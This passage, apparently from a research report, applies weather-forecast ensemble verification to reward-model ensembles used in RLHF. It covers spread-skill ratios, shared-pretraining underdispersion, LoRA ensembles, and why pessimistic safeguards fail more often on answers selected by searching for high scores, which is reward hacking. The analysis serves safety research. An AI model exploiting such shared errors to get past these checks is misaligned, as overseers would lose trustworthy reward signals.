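Chance makes every histogram uneven, so *Alternatives to the Chi-Square Test for Evaluating Rank Histograms from Ensemble Forecasts* (2005) discusses formal tests for flatness. With five members, counting the cases in which the true value falls outside the ensemble's range is often enough. In 100 independent cases, a perfect ensemble should have about 33, give or take 5, while one whose errors correlate at 0.8 should have about 58. The cases must be independent. *Rank Histograms and Correlations* (2010) finds that correlation over time and correlation between members distort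 the histogram.

### Whether wide spreads go with large errors

An ensemble with the same spread every day could have a ratio of spread to error of 1 and a flat histogram, but its spread wouldn't help a safeguard identify the doubtful cases. Correlating spread with error across cases tests for this, but the correlation is weak even in a perfect ensemble. The spread describes a range of possible errors, and each case supplies only one of them, so a forecast with a wide spread will often be nearly right by luck.

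*Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, by Grimit and Mass, gives an upper limit of √(2/π), about 0.80, for the correlation between the standard deviation of a perfect ensemble and the absolute error of its mean. The ensemble only approaches this limit if its spread varies enormously from case to case, so in practice the correlation is lower. For variance and squared error the limit is 0.577, according to *POETS* (2026), which tests an ensemble of language models on designing molecules. *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, by Hopson, Weiss and Webster, reports correlations of 0.33 to 0.41 for the European ensemble's forecasts of rain over the Brahmaputra basin, where a perfect ensemble with the same spreads would have had 0.49 to 0.68.

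Even a perfect ensemble could have a rank correlation as weak as the 0.36 that Gleave and Irving found. Grimit and Mass simulate a perfect ensemble by drawing a spread at random for each case, then drawing the members and the truth from the same normal distribution with that spread. They note that in real weather ensembles, the logarithm of the spread typically has a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5. With that much variation and a very large number of members, the rank correlation in a perfect ensemble is about 0.30 to 0.45.

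So the correlation of 0.36 could be close to the best possible or far below it, depending on how much the reward models' spread varied. The comparison is rough, because Gleave and Irving measured disagreement and error on probabilities rather than normally distributed scores. They also found that the correlation rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, but some rise would occur even in a perfect ensemble, because three members give a very noisy estimate of the spread.

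A better check is to sort the cases by spread, divide them into bins of equal size, and compute the spread-skill ratio in each bin. Spread is then compared with the typical error of many similar cases instead of a single error. Leutbecher used 20 bins to test forecasts of 500 hPa height in the northern mid-latitudes in the winter of 2008–09. In one-day forecasts, the European, UK and US ensembles had too much spread in the cases where they were widest and too little where they were narrowest. The Canadian ensemble had the most reliable spread, even though its mean had the largest errors.

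Sorting cases by spread can mislead when the ensemble is small, because the variance of five members is a poor estimate of the true variance. If a perfect five-member ensemble had the same true spread in every case, the fifth of cases with the smallest measured spread would still have a ratio of about 0.5, and the fifth with the largest would have about 1.5. A researcher who did not know about this sampling error would conclude that the ensemble was badly miscalibrated at both ends. Hopson and colleagues' remedy is to pick one member at random, treat it as the truth, and run the same test on the remaining members. The result shows what a perfect ensemble of nearly the same size would look like.

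An ensemble can pick out the doubtful cases without having the right amount of spread. Toth, Zhu and Marchok (2000), in *On the Ability of Ensembles to Distinguish Between Forecasts*, divided the usual range of 500 hPa heights into ten equally likely intervals and counted how many of 14 US ensemble members fell into the interval with the most members. In the 10–15% of cases with the most agreement, the one-day forecast for that interval was right 92% of the time. In the 10–15% with the least agreement, it was right 36% of the time. Halving the spread of every forecast around its mean would make the ensemble much too narrow, but ranking the cases by agreement would still give much the same order.

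### The same tests for reward models

With a reward model ensemble, the main difficulty is the lack of an observation to check each score against. The procedure might go as follows:

1. Choose separate sets of ordinary answers, unfamiliar answers and answers optimised against the ensemble. Decide in advance how large a shortage of spread would matter.
2. Collect several independent human judgments of each answer or pair of answers, or use tasks whose results a computer can check.
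3. Put the members' scores and the judgments on a common scale.
4. Compute the spread-skill ratio for each set, after removing the noise in the judgments from the squared error.
5. Count how often the truth falls outside the members.
6. Sort the cases by spread and compare the ratio in each bin with a benchmark in which one member stands in for the truth.
7. Repeat all of this on the same answers with a pretrain ensemble.

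The last step is needed because a low ratio does not identify its own cause.

### Noisy and binary judgments

Human ratings contain far larger errors than weather observations do, and these errors can make an ensemble look too narrow. Suppose five reward models have a spread of 0.5 points and are calibrated, so the squared error of their mean averages 0.3. If individual raters' judgments vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, comparing the mean with a single rating adds 1 to the average squared error. The ratio then appears to be √(0.3/1.3), or 0.48, so the ensemble looks about half as wide as it should be. Using the average of four raters instead raises the ratio to 0.74. Testers can correct for the noise by estimating it from how much raters differ on the same answer and subtracting its contribution from the squared error.

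Most preference data is harder to use because each judgment records only which of two answers a person preferred. Suppose 70% of people would prefer answer A, and the ensemble's pooled prediction is 60%. The prediction is off by 0.1, or 0.01 when squared. But if it is compared with single votes, counted as 1 for A and 0 for the other answer, the squared error averages 0.22, of which 0.21 is voting noise.

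Two independent votes on the same pair avoid this problem. Subtracting the prediction from each vote and multiplying the two results gives a product that averages exactly 0.01, because independent noise cancels on average. Measuring an error of this size to within about a fifth of its value would take roughly 12,000 pairs with two votes each, or 500 pairs with ten votes each. This method cannot separate the error from the noise in a dataset with a single vote per pair, however large.

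Votes also complicate the rank histogram, because the truth then contains noise that the members' predictions lack. One way to make the comparison fair is to add the same noise to the members. If ten people judged a pair, the researcher can simulate ten votes from each member's predicted probability and rank the real count among the simulated ones. Many counts will be equal, and the researcher should break these ties at random, because always placing the truth below an equal member would bias the histogram. Ratings in whole points also need random tie-breaking, and it helps to round the members' scores too. If the voting noise is much larger than the members' disagreement, the histogram will look almost flat for any ensemble, so a flat histogram based on a few votes is weak evidence that the ensemble is wide enough.

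None of this removes mistakes that the raters share. If most people believe a confident but wrong answer, more votes will only add support for it, and reward models trained on similar votes will seem right.

### Other sources of truth

For some tasks, a computer can check the answer, for example by running a program's tests. This avoids human error, but such tasks cover only part of what people want from a language model. For questions of taste or helpfulness, researchers have used another model's judgments in place of the truth.

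Gleave and Irving trained one reward model, which they called an oracle, on a full set of human comparisons of summaries. They then trained the ensemble on a smaller number of comparisons, with labels drawn at random from the oracle's probabilities. They therefore knew the right probability for every pair and had no voting noise to remove. But the oracle is itself a fine-tuned language model, so its outputs may be unusually easy for other fine-tuned language models to learn. The test also misses any error about real people's preferences that the oracle and the ensemble share, so it probably underestimates the shared error.

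Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used larger language models as a reference when they compared disagreement with error on individual passages of text. For example, they treated a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters as the truth when they tested smaller Qwen models. Their estimate of how much error the disagreement captures depended on which reference they chose. A comparison within the Qwen family would also miss any mistake that all its models share.

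*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns of the same problem with a held-out reward model, which can share training data, architecture, stylistic preferences or blind spots with the ensemble it is supposed to check. A model used as the truth should therefore come from a different developer and be trained on different data if possible. Even then, a good ratio is less convincing than one based on human judgments, and errors in the reference model might cause a bad one.

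### Putting scores on one scale

Reward models can differ in scale as well as by a constant, and their scores can flatten out at different points for very good answers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* points out that unless someone corrects for these differences, disagreement may reflect units rather than uncertainty. The ensemble can then look wider than it is, which can hide underdispersion.

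The simplest way to remove constant offsets is to test the difference between each member's scores for two answers to the same prompt, because the offsets cancel. In the Bradley-Terry model, this difference is also the log odds that people prefer the first answer to the second, so it has the same meaning for every member.

When a safeguard uses single scores, a researcher can instead subtract each member's average score over a set of answers. Meteorologists do something similar when they measure seasonal forecasts as departures from normal. Roberts and Leutbecher found that when the average comes from only a few cases, and is therefore uncertain, common ways of subtracting it change the error of the ensemble mean but not the spread. With five years of past forecasts, the ratio between spread and error varied by up to 12% either way depending on the method. Computing the average separately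 for each member and for the truth, over the same cases, removes this distortion. For reward models, where a prompt may have only four or five answers, this means subtracting each member's own average from its scores and the average human rating from the human ratings, over the same answers.

The members' scores need to be on the same scale as the human ratings, but fitting each member to the ratings separately would remove some of the disagreement the test is meant to measure, along with the difference in units. It is safer to put the members on a common scale first, then use separate data to fit a single conversion from the pooled score to the ratings, and apply that conversion to every member.

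### Ordinary, unfamiliar and optimised answers

An early weather ensemble could be too wide on day 1 and too narrow on day 7, so an average over all lead times would have hidden both errors. Reward models have no lead time, but an input's distance from their training data may play a similar role.

Ordinary answers are sampled at random from the model whose outputs the reward models will score, using prompts like those in training. Unfamiliar answers come from a different source. Gleave and Irving, for example, trained on summaries of Reddit posts and kept 2,284 comparisons of news summaries as a separate check. Disagreement usually grows on unfamiliar material. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the log-loss spread, a measure of disagreement based on prediction error, was higher on chess games, written music, chemical formulas and computer-checkable proofs than on ordinary web text. But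 errors grow there too, and only the ratio of spread to error shows whether the spread has grown in proportion.

Optimised answers are either the highest-scoring of many candidates or the output of a model trained on the scores with reinforcement learning. For these answers, the ratio can fall even if the reward models stay the same. Suppose true quality varies between candidates with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the shared and individual errors of five reward models each have a standard deviation of 0.5 and are unrelated to quality. On random candidates the ratio is 1. Among 100 candidates, the one with the highest pooled score is overrated by about 0.66 points on average, because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise them. The members' scores for it are no more spread out than usual, so over many such searches the ratio falls to about 0.66.

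An ensemble that passes the test on ordinary answers can therefore still be too narrow where a safeguard relies on it most. Conversely, someone who tests only the answers selected by a search would find a low ratio and might wrongly conclude that the ensemble is underdispersed in general.

Several answers to one prompt are not independent cases, so a thousand answers to 50 prompts may contain little more information than 50 answers. Leutbecher recommends estimating the uncertainty of the comparison by resampling blocks of neighbouring dates, because the weather on one day resembles the weather on the next. For reward models, the equivalent is to resample whole prompts with all their answers.

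### Tests on language models so far

No published study appears to have computed a spread-skill ratio or a rank histogram for an ensemble of language models, though some address related questions.

*RewardUQ* comes closest to testing the size of the spread. It turns the members' scores into upper and lower bounds on the probability that people prefer one answer to another, sorts the bounds into bins, and compares them with how often people did prefer that answer. It penalizes an ensemble only when the observed frequency lies outside a bin's average bounds, so extremely wide bounds would incur no penalty, and errors in opposite directions within a bin can cancel. Each bound also combines the highest plausible score for one answer with the lowest for the other, so if the members' scores differ only by a constant, the bounds are wide even though every member predicts the same probability.

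Gleave and Irving correlate disagreement with error, as does *POETS*, which presents the correlation as evidence of calibration. But such a correlation cannot show whether the spread is the right size. Gleave and Irving also found that the pooled probabilities of their reward models matched people's choices well, but that tells us little about whether the members disagree by the right amount. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* checked whether ten reward models on a shared base disagree about benchmark answers. They do, but measuring how much they disagree does not show whether they disagree enough.

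### What would count against underdispersion

If fine-tuned ensembles are not underdispersed, their corrected ratio should be close to 1 or higher once judgment noise is removed. To support that conclusion, the ratio's uncertainty range must be narrow enough to rule out a serious shortage of spread. A ratio of 0.95 would be strong evidence against underdispersion for that type of answer if the range were 0.9 to 1, but inconclusive if it were 0.5 to 1.4. The truth should also fall outside the range of a five-member ensemble about a third of the time, and the ratios in the bins should resemble those of the benchmark in which a member stands in for the truth.

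The results may well differ between the three types of answer. A ratio near 1 on ordinary and unfamiliar answers but 0.6 on optimised ones would suggest that the search causes the drop and that the ensemble is otherwise sound. The simulation above could then be used to estimate how much of the drop to expect from selection alone.

Testing whether shared pretraining is the cause requires a separate comparison with a pretrain ensemble of the same size, fine-tuned on the same data. If that ensemble's ratio were equally low on the same answers, the cause would have to be something both ensembles share, such as the human comparisons or the architecture.

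## How much disagreement is lost when models share pretraining

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made a comparison of this kind, although their models predict the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one) and do not score answers. They measured how much language models disagree when trained entirely separately, and how much less they disagree when they share the first part of a training run. The disagreement between separately trained models amounts to only a small part of their error, and sharing the first five-eighths of training removes about 70% of that disagreement.

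### Dividing the avoidable loss

A model's log loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Even a perfect predictor would have some log loss, because a sentence can continue in many ways. If *E* is this unavoidable minimum, the average member's avoidable loss splits into two parts:

average member's loss − *E* = (average member's loss − pooled loss) + (pooled loss − *E*)

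The first bracket is the log-loss spread, which is visible in the models' disagreement, and the second is the avoidable loss that remains after pooling. The equation holds for any ensemble because the pooled loss cancels out.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mostly pool by averaging the members' log probabilities and rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to one. The log-loss spread then depends only on the predictions, not on which token came next, and is zero if all the members agree. The second bracket depends on *E*, which nobody knows exactly.

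Suppose the next word is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and two models give "yes" probabilities of 90% and 70%. Their avoidable losses are 0.511 and 0.087 nats, an average of 0.299. The pooled prediction is 82%, with an avoidable loss of 0.265 nats. Pooling removes only 0.034 nats, so the models' disagreement reflects 11% of their average loss. The other 89% remains because both models lean towards "yes". If their probabilities had been 90% and 10%, the pooled prediction would have been exactly right and their disagreement would have reflected the whole loss.

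In the simple model of shared and individual error, an ensemble has the right spread when the two kinds of error have equal variance. Disagreement then accounts for half of a member's squared error. Log loss behaves like squared error when the predictions are close together, so if disagreement accounts for a share *f* of a member's error in a large ensemble, the spread-skill ratio is roughly √(*f*/(1 − *f*)). Ravanbakhsh and colleagues do not make this conversion, and it is only approximate, but it puts their results on the same scale as the weather ensembles.

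### Entirely separate training runs

Most of the models in the study come from public families whose developers had already repeated training with different random seeds. Pythia has six to ten usable runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 405 million parameters. DataDecide has three runs at each size from 7 million to 1.3 billion, and Delphi has three at each size from 447 million to 9.7 billion. Runs of the same size share an architecture and a source of training text.

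Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained small models, which read text one byte at a time and have 0.86 to 170 million parameters. They paired similar-sized models from two generations of Alibaba's Qwen family, which differ in their data and training methods as well as their seeds. For the main comparison they used web text from August 2026, which the public models had probably not seen in training.

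In the Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi ensembles, disagreement equaled 5% to 15% of the average member's avoidable loss, after a correction for ensemble size. By the conversion above, this is a spread-skill ratio of about 0.24 to 0.42. So even ensembles whose members share no training appear to be heavily underdispersed at predicting text.

This is likely because separately pretrained members still have the same size and learn from the same text. A network of a given size can capture only so much about language, and every run of that size probably misses much the same things.

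Both parts of the avoidable loss shrink as models grow, each roughly as a power of the number of parameters *N*. The log-loss spread is proportional to *N* to the power −γ, with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20. The hidden part follows a similar law with a larger exponent:

| Model family | Exponent for spread | Exponent for hidden loss | Visible share projected at a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
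| Byte-level models | 0.08 | 0.17 | 13% (11–14%) |
| Qwen pairs | 0.12 | 0.28 | 33% (17–42%) |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.15 | 0.26 | 19% (11–23%) |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 17% (10–20%) |
| Pythia | 0.20 | 0.29 | 19% (12–23%) |
| Delphi | 0.20 | 0.33 | 20% (11–25%) |

Across these families, a model with ten times as many parameters has 17 to 37% less spread but 32 to 53% less hidden loss. The visible share therefore grows with model size. In the Delphi family, it rose from 9% in the smallest models to 14% in the largest.

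This makes an earlier finding look less alarming. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, showed that disagreement collapses as networks get larger, and suggested that a large network behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones. If each member has already averaged away many of its own quirks, the members would disagree less. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also find that disagreement shrinks, but the error not reflected in that disagreement shrinks faster, so ensembles of large networks should be less underdispersed than ensembles of small ones. But every projection in the table is still below one half, and a trillion parameters is far beyond the sizes used in the fits.

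### How much depends on the unavoidable loss

The visible share depends on *E*, the unavoidable loss, but the log-loss spread does not. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted curves to the losses of 28 ensembles and estimated *E* at 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The top of the range is the lowest loss of any model they tested, because *E* cannot be higher than a loss a model has already achieved.

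The shares of 5 to 15% use this highest value, so they are close to the largest the measurements allow. With the lowest value, the share for the largest Delphi models falls from 14% to about 9%. We can therefore be more confident that these ensembles are too narrow than that they improve with size. If *E* were below about 0.14 to 0.20, depending on the family, the visible share would shrink as models grew.

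Treating avoidable loss as missing knowledge also requires the models to be calibrated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this by fitting corrections to the models' probabilities and applying them to new text. The corrections reduced loss by less than 1% of the avoidable loss for the byte-level models, and by less than 0.34% of the total log loss for 45 public ones. Pretrained models are nearly calibrated, but fine-tuning often makes them overconfident.

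A spread that is much too narrow can still indicate which passages have larger errors. In the largest models of the four public families, the spread explained 27 to 54% of the variation in estimated error between passages, while the entropy of a single model's prediction explained 10 to 27%. In the byte-level models, entropy explained more of the variation than the spread did at every size.

### Splitting one training run

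To find out how much disagreement models lose by sharing training, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained byte-level models of six sizes on 200 bytes of text per parameter. They saved a copy of each model after 1, 5, 25 and 125 bytes per parameter, then trained a second model from each copy. The second model saw the same remaining text as the original but in a different order, and all of its weights could change. They compared each original and its second model with a pair of models that had different starting weights and saw all their text in different orders.

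They also froze the model at the latest of these points and trained pairs of LoRA corrections on the remaining text. The table shows how much of the spread between separate runs remained in each case. Since log-loss spread behaves like a variance, the last column gives its square root.

| Training shared | Log-loss spread kept | As a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90–104% | 95–102% |
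| 2.5% | 83–97% | 91–99% |
| 12.5% | 66–72% | 81–85% |
| 62.5% | 25–38% | 50–62% |
| 62.5%, then LoRA only | 9–18% | 30–42% |

If *b* is the point where the runs split and *T* is the full length of training, a simple formula describes the fully trained branches:

share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 × (*b*/*T*)^0.445

Splitting the models halfway through training loses about 63% of the spread. Splitting them with 10% of training left would lose about 82%, but that is an extrapolation, because the latest split in the experiment came with 37.5% of training left.

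The LoRA pairs had a quarter to half the spread of fully trained branches from the same point. The formula predicts that those branches keep about 30% of the spread, so the LoRA pairs should keep roughly 8 to 15%, or 28 to 39% when measured as a standard deviation. The direct measurements in the table, which use different text, are slightly higher.

The lost disagreement becomes shared error. With 2.8-million-parameter models, members had an average log loss of 1.542 bits per byte whether the pair had split late or trained separately, so testing them one at a time would not distinguish the pairs. Pooling reduced that loss by 0.030 bits for the separate pair but by only 0.007 for the pair that split late. The visible share therefore fell from about 6.4% to 1.6%, halving the implied spread-skill ratio from 0.26 to 0.13.

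Members that start with the same weights can still disagree if they train apart for long enough. Branches that split off after 0.5% of training started with nearly the same weights as the original model and saw the same text, but by the end they disagreed with it almost as much as a separate run would. The final weights of the original and the branch had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.58 after the earliest split, and 0.94 to 0.97 after the latest.

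*Asymmetric Duos* (2025) gives a common explanation for the lack of diversity in fine-tune ensembles. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to settle in the same basin, a connected region of weights where the training loss is low. Their solutions are therefore similar, whereas models trained from separate starting points can reach different ones. The weight correlations fit this explanation but do not prove it, because two networks can behave alike with very different weights.

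### How far this applies to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is like a very late split, usually with far less than 10% of the training left, so a fine-tuned ensemble might have almost no spread. The formula can't be used to estimate how much remains, because it predicts that 14% of the spread survives even when the members share all of their training. Such members would be identical and have no spread.

Fine-tuning also changes the task. The branches in the experiment kept predicting the same kind of text, whereas a reward model has a new output layer and is trained on a fairly small set of human preferences. Reward models in an ensemble may disagree about what people prefer even if they represent language in the same way. Some of their errors will come from having too few comparisons, and members trained on different samples can expose these errors by disagreeing. Other errors will occur because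 the pretrained model never learned to detect something, such as a subtle factual mistake, and every member will probably miss it. The branching experiment does not measure how common each kind of error is.

The table may also overstate how much spread is lost in the models that people actually fine-tune, because those are larger than the models tested. Among fully trained branches from the latest point, the largest models kept 38% of the spread and most of the smaller ones kept 25 to 32%. If this trend continued up to 8 billion parameters, about half the spread would survive. That is a long extrapolation from models with at most 170 million parameters, and there was only one original model and one branch for each size and splitting point.

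The LoRA result has a similar weakness. The LoRA members used a different optimizer from the fully trained branches, with a learning rate chosen on the smallest model, so the low rank may not be the only reason for their lack of spread. They also learned less, since even a pooled LoRA pair had a higher loss than a single fully trained branch. People normally use LoRA to teach a model a new task rather than to finish its pretraining.

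### LoRA ensembles on practical tasks

The most favourable evidence for LoRA ensembles comes from image classification. *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) compared them with ensembles of fully fine-tuned models. In 16-member ensembles classifying photographs of skin lesions, the LoRA members disagreed with one another more often. Their weight updates also pointed in almost unrelated directions, while the fully fine-tuned members stayed close to the pretrained weights.

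Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that this comparison has a different baseline, because all the fully fine-tuned members came from one pretrained network. A LoRA ensemble could therefore be more diverse than the fully fine-tuned ensemble and still be much less diverse than an ensemble of separately pretrained networks.

The baseline does not fully resolve the conflict, because Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also compared LoRA with full training from a shared starting point and found that the LoRA members disagreed less. The results may differ because the fully trained members moved further in their experiment. Those members had more than a third of the training left in which to drift apart, whereas full fine-tuning on a small image dataset barely changes the weights. If so, neither method produces more diverse members in general.

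Mühlematter and colleagues also found that LoRA ensembles were better calibrated. The figures below are calibration errors, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy:

| Task | One fully fine-tuned model | Fully fine-tuned ensemble | One LoRA model | LoRA ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 100 classes | 14.5% | 10.0% | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| Skin lesions | 13.9% | 10.5% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
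| Plant and animal species | 29.3% | 19.9% | 9.6% | 4.5% |

In all three tasks, a single LoRA model was better calibrated than a whole ensemble of fully fine-tuned models. A single model has no disagreement, so much of the improvement must come from LoRA itself, perhaps because training fewer weights limits overfitting. In the first task, adding LoRA members made calibration worse because the ensemble became underconfident. In the other two, pooling more than halved the remaining error, so the members differed in useful ways. None of these figures measures disagreement relative to error.

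LoRA itself helps less consistently in language tasks. Trojan and Gebala (2026), in *HypeLoRA*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa both ways. LoRA cut the calibration error from 7.2% to 3.6% on judging whether a passage answers a question, but raised it from 3.5% to 4.6% on judging the sentiment of film reviews.

*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested LoRA ensembles of a larger language model, Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on several sets of multiple-choice questions. Ensembling reduced the calibration error in all ten comparisons, but often only slightly, and the ensembles remained clearly overconfident. On a small set of common-sense puzzles, the error was 17.0% for one LoRA model and 14.7% for the ensemble. For models trained on elementary science and tested on college physics, it fell from 38.4% to 26.8%,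 while the ensemble answered only 44% of the questions correctly.

One would expect this if the members shared most of their overconfidence. But the shared pretrained model cannot be the whole cause. With the same base model, an older method called Laplace-LoRA, which estimates the uncertainty in the weights around a single LoRA solution, had an error of 4.2% on the puzzles and 13.2% on college physics. Much of the overconfidence therefore seems to come from how each member learns the task, and a method can correct it without a second pretrained model.

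An ensemble can also be less accurate than a single model on data from a new source. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, trained five LoRA members to answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, varying only the random seed. On X-rays from the source used in training, the ensemble was right 85.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a single model. On X-rays from a different hospital, the ensemble's accuracy fell to 72.6%, while the single model's was 91.4%. The ensemble's uncertainty was also worse at identifying wrong answers.

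The five models shared the same pretraining and recipe, but their accuracy on unfamiliar images from the new hospital ranged from 52% to 92%. The problem was therefore weak members pulling down the average, not too little disagreement. The single model happened to be nearly as good as the best member, which made the ensemble look worse than it would have beside a typical member. This result shows that a shared base does not always make members behave alike.

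How much LoRA members disagree also depends on their settings. In *POETS*, raising the rank from 16 to 256 increased the disagreement between members. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found the same effect only in their larger models. Going from the lowest rank to the highest raised the share of spread kept from 10% to 18% in their largest model, but lowered it from 11% to 9% in the smallest model they tested this on. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that when all members had the same rank and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), their predictions converged and their disagreement became less informative.

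*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) describes ensembles whose members share even more than LoRA members do, since each adjusts only the strengths of patterns already in the pretrained weights. It reports uncertainty estimates comparable to those of ordinary ensembles, for models with 22 million to 7 billion parameters. This is encouraging but doesn't settle the question, because the ordinary ensembles may themselves have too little spread.

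*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that ensembles of fine-tuned classifiers were better calibrated on unfamiliar images than their individual members. But it drew the members at random from a pool of classifiers fine-tuned from several pretrained models, so the members of many ensembles may not have shared a pretrained model.

### The matching fault in weather ensembles

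Early weather ensembles had too little spread either because their disturbances died away, as in Hollingsworth's attempt, or because all the members used the same forecast model and so shared its errors.

Something like Hollingsworth's problem could happen in fine-tuning if the training examples pulled every member towards the same answers. The early branches are evidence against this as a general explanation, since they began with almost no differences and ended with nearly as much spread as separate runs. When the members trained separately for much less time, most of that spread never developed, and both models kept the shared run's mistakes.

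The disagreement lost to shared pretraining looks more like unrepresented model error, where what the pretrained model failed to learn corresponds to the forecast model's faulty formulas. Making ensemble members differ more while they share a pretrained model does not show how a different pretrained model would have answered. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded a branch for disagreeing with the original, almost all of the extra spread came with worse predictions.

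Some of the error that fine-tuned models share comes from their particular pretraining run. A second run would reveal it, as the Canadian service's second forecast model revealed some of the errors of its first. The rest is common to every run with the same design and data, so an ensemble of separately pretrained models cannot reveal it. Similarly, a set of forecast models with equally coarse grids cannot show a storm too small for any of them to represent. Adding the second Canadian model did not produce enough spread, and neither did separate pretraining.

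Still, an ensemble built on a shared model can have a wide enough spread. Almeida and colleagues trained a weather ensemble to have the right spread, and its random disturbances only had to be about as large as the pretrained network's errors, without reproducing them.

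## What a narrow ensemble does to a pessimistic safeguard

When an ensemble's spread is too small, a safeguard that subtracts the spread from the score subtracts too little. On randomly chosen answers, the safeguard then fails several times as often as its designer intended. It fails far more often on answers that a search has picked for their high scores, and subtracting more may not prevent those failures.

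### The rules

Suppose *M* reward models score an answer, and their scores have mean *m* and spread *s*. The safeguards described earlier can then be written as exact rules:

- Lower bound: use *m* − *ks* as the score, where *k* sets how cautious the rule is.
- Lowest score: use the smallest of the *M* scores.
- Threshold: refuse the answer, or refer it to a human, if *s* is above some limit.

Coste and colleagues use a version of the lower bound that subtracts a multiple λ of the variance instead of the spread. A narrow ensemble weakens this penalty more. If the spread is half what it should be, a penalty proportional to the spread is half the right size, but one proportional to the variance is a quarter of the right size.

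Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of these rules from one formula:

cautious score = −β log(average of *e*^(−*r*/β))

The average is over the possible scores *r*. The formula gives the worst score that an imagined adversary could arrange by shifting belief towards the lower scores, when every shift carries a penalty proportional to β. If β is very large, the penalty prevents any shift and the result is the mean. If β is close to zero, the result is the lowest member's score. If the possible scores follow a normal distribution, the result is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

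The theory therefore fixes the size of the penalty, whereas Coste and colleagues tuned λ. Hahami and colleagues suspect that a tuned λ may have compensated for a spread of the wrong size. The theoretical value doesn't provide that correction, so the ensemble has to be calibrated.

They also criticise large variance penalties for producing scores below every member's own score, which no reweighting of the members could justify. The usual lower bound often does this. For example, the scores 9, 9, 9, 9 and 4 have a mean of 8 and a spread of 2.24, so with *k* = 2 the bound is about 3.5. In any group of five, no member can be more than 1.79 spreads from the mean, so a bound with *k* = 2 is always below the lowest score. This is reasonable if the members are a sample of what might be true and not a complete list, because even in a perfect ensemble of five, the truth is below all the members in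 one case in six.

### How often the bound fails

A lower bound fails when the true score is below it, because even the pessimistic score is then too high. The earlier simple model of shared and individual error gives an illustrative failure rate, again assuming normal errors.

In a perfect ensemble of five members, the shared and individual errors have equal variance, and the members' errors correlate at 0.5. The error of the mean has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 1.10 times the spread. With *k* = 2, the bound is two spreads below the mean, or 1.83 standard deviations of that error, so the truth falls below the bound in 3.4% of cases.

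If the errors correlate at 0.8, the shared variance is four times the individual variance. The error of the mean then has a standard deviation of √(4 + 1/5), or 2.05 times the spread. Two spreads are less than one standard deviation of that error, so the bound fails in 16.5% of cases.

| Rule, with five members | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus 2 × long-run spread | 3.4% | 16.5% | 25% |
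| Mean minus 2 × spread measured on each answer | 7.1% | 19.2% | 27% |
| Lowest score | 17% | 29% | 35% |

The middle row is closer to what a working safeguard would do, since a working safeguard has only five scores to measure the spread for each answer. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error of a variance estimated from five members at 71%. When the five scores happen to be close together, the penalty is too small even in a perfect ensemble.

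Adding members does little for a lower bound when the errors are mostly shared. With 50 members and a correlation of 0.8, the long-run version still fails in 16% of cases. The lowest-score rule's failure rate falls more, from 29% with five members to about 14% with 50, but the extra members provide no information about the shared error. The rate falls only because the rule becomes more cautious, since the lowest of 50 scores is usually further below the mean than the lowest of five.

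A threshold on disagreement fails completely if disagreement is unrelated to the error of the ensemble mean. Refusing the 20% of answers with the most disagreement would then leave answers that are, on average, as wrong as the full set.

The effect of a limit in fixed units also depends on the size of the spread. Suppose a safeguard refers an answer to a human when the spread exceeds 1 point. If every spread is half what it should be, an answer that should have a spread of 1.6 points has one of 0.8, and nobody reviews it. A safeguard that refers the 5% of answers with the largest spreads would be unaffected, provided that every spread is too small by the same factor.

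### Searching for high scores

In the earlier example of a search through 100 candidate answers, five reward models overrated the winner by about 0.66 points on average. If the ensemble has the right spread on random answers, the lower bound with *k* = 2 fails for about 25% of such winners, compared with 3.4% of random answers. If the members are just as accurate individually but their errors correlate at 0.8, the bound fails for about 67% of the winners.

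Averaging the members removes much of the individual error, so a very high pooled score usually reflects real quality, shared error or both. A search for high scores cannot tell these apart. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* derives a limit on the damage. If the members have no average bias on a prompt, the expected overestimate for the best of *K* candidates is at most

√(2*v* log *K*)

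where *v* is the variance of the pooled error. The limit grows slowly, by about 41% when the number of candidates rises from 100 to 10,000, but it never stops growing. It also assumes that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with variance *v*. If the search adapts to earlier scores, as reinforcement learning does, that assumption has to keep holding for the answers the search moves towards.

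Averaging doesn't remove errors that the members share, so five members whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 reduce *v* only as much as 1.2 members with uncorrelated errors would. Only errors that differ between answers affect which one is chosen. The best answer still scores highest if every reward model overrates all answers to a prompt by two points, but if they all overrate long answers, a long answer may be chosen over a better one.

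A penalty does not necessarily change which answer wins. With a lower bound, answer B overtakes answer A only if

*k*(*s*_A − *s*_B) > *m*_A − *m*_B

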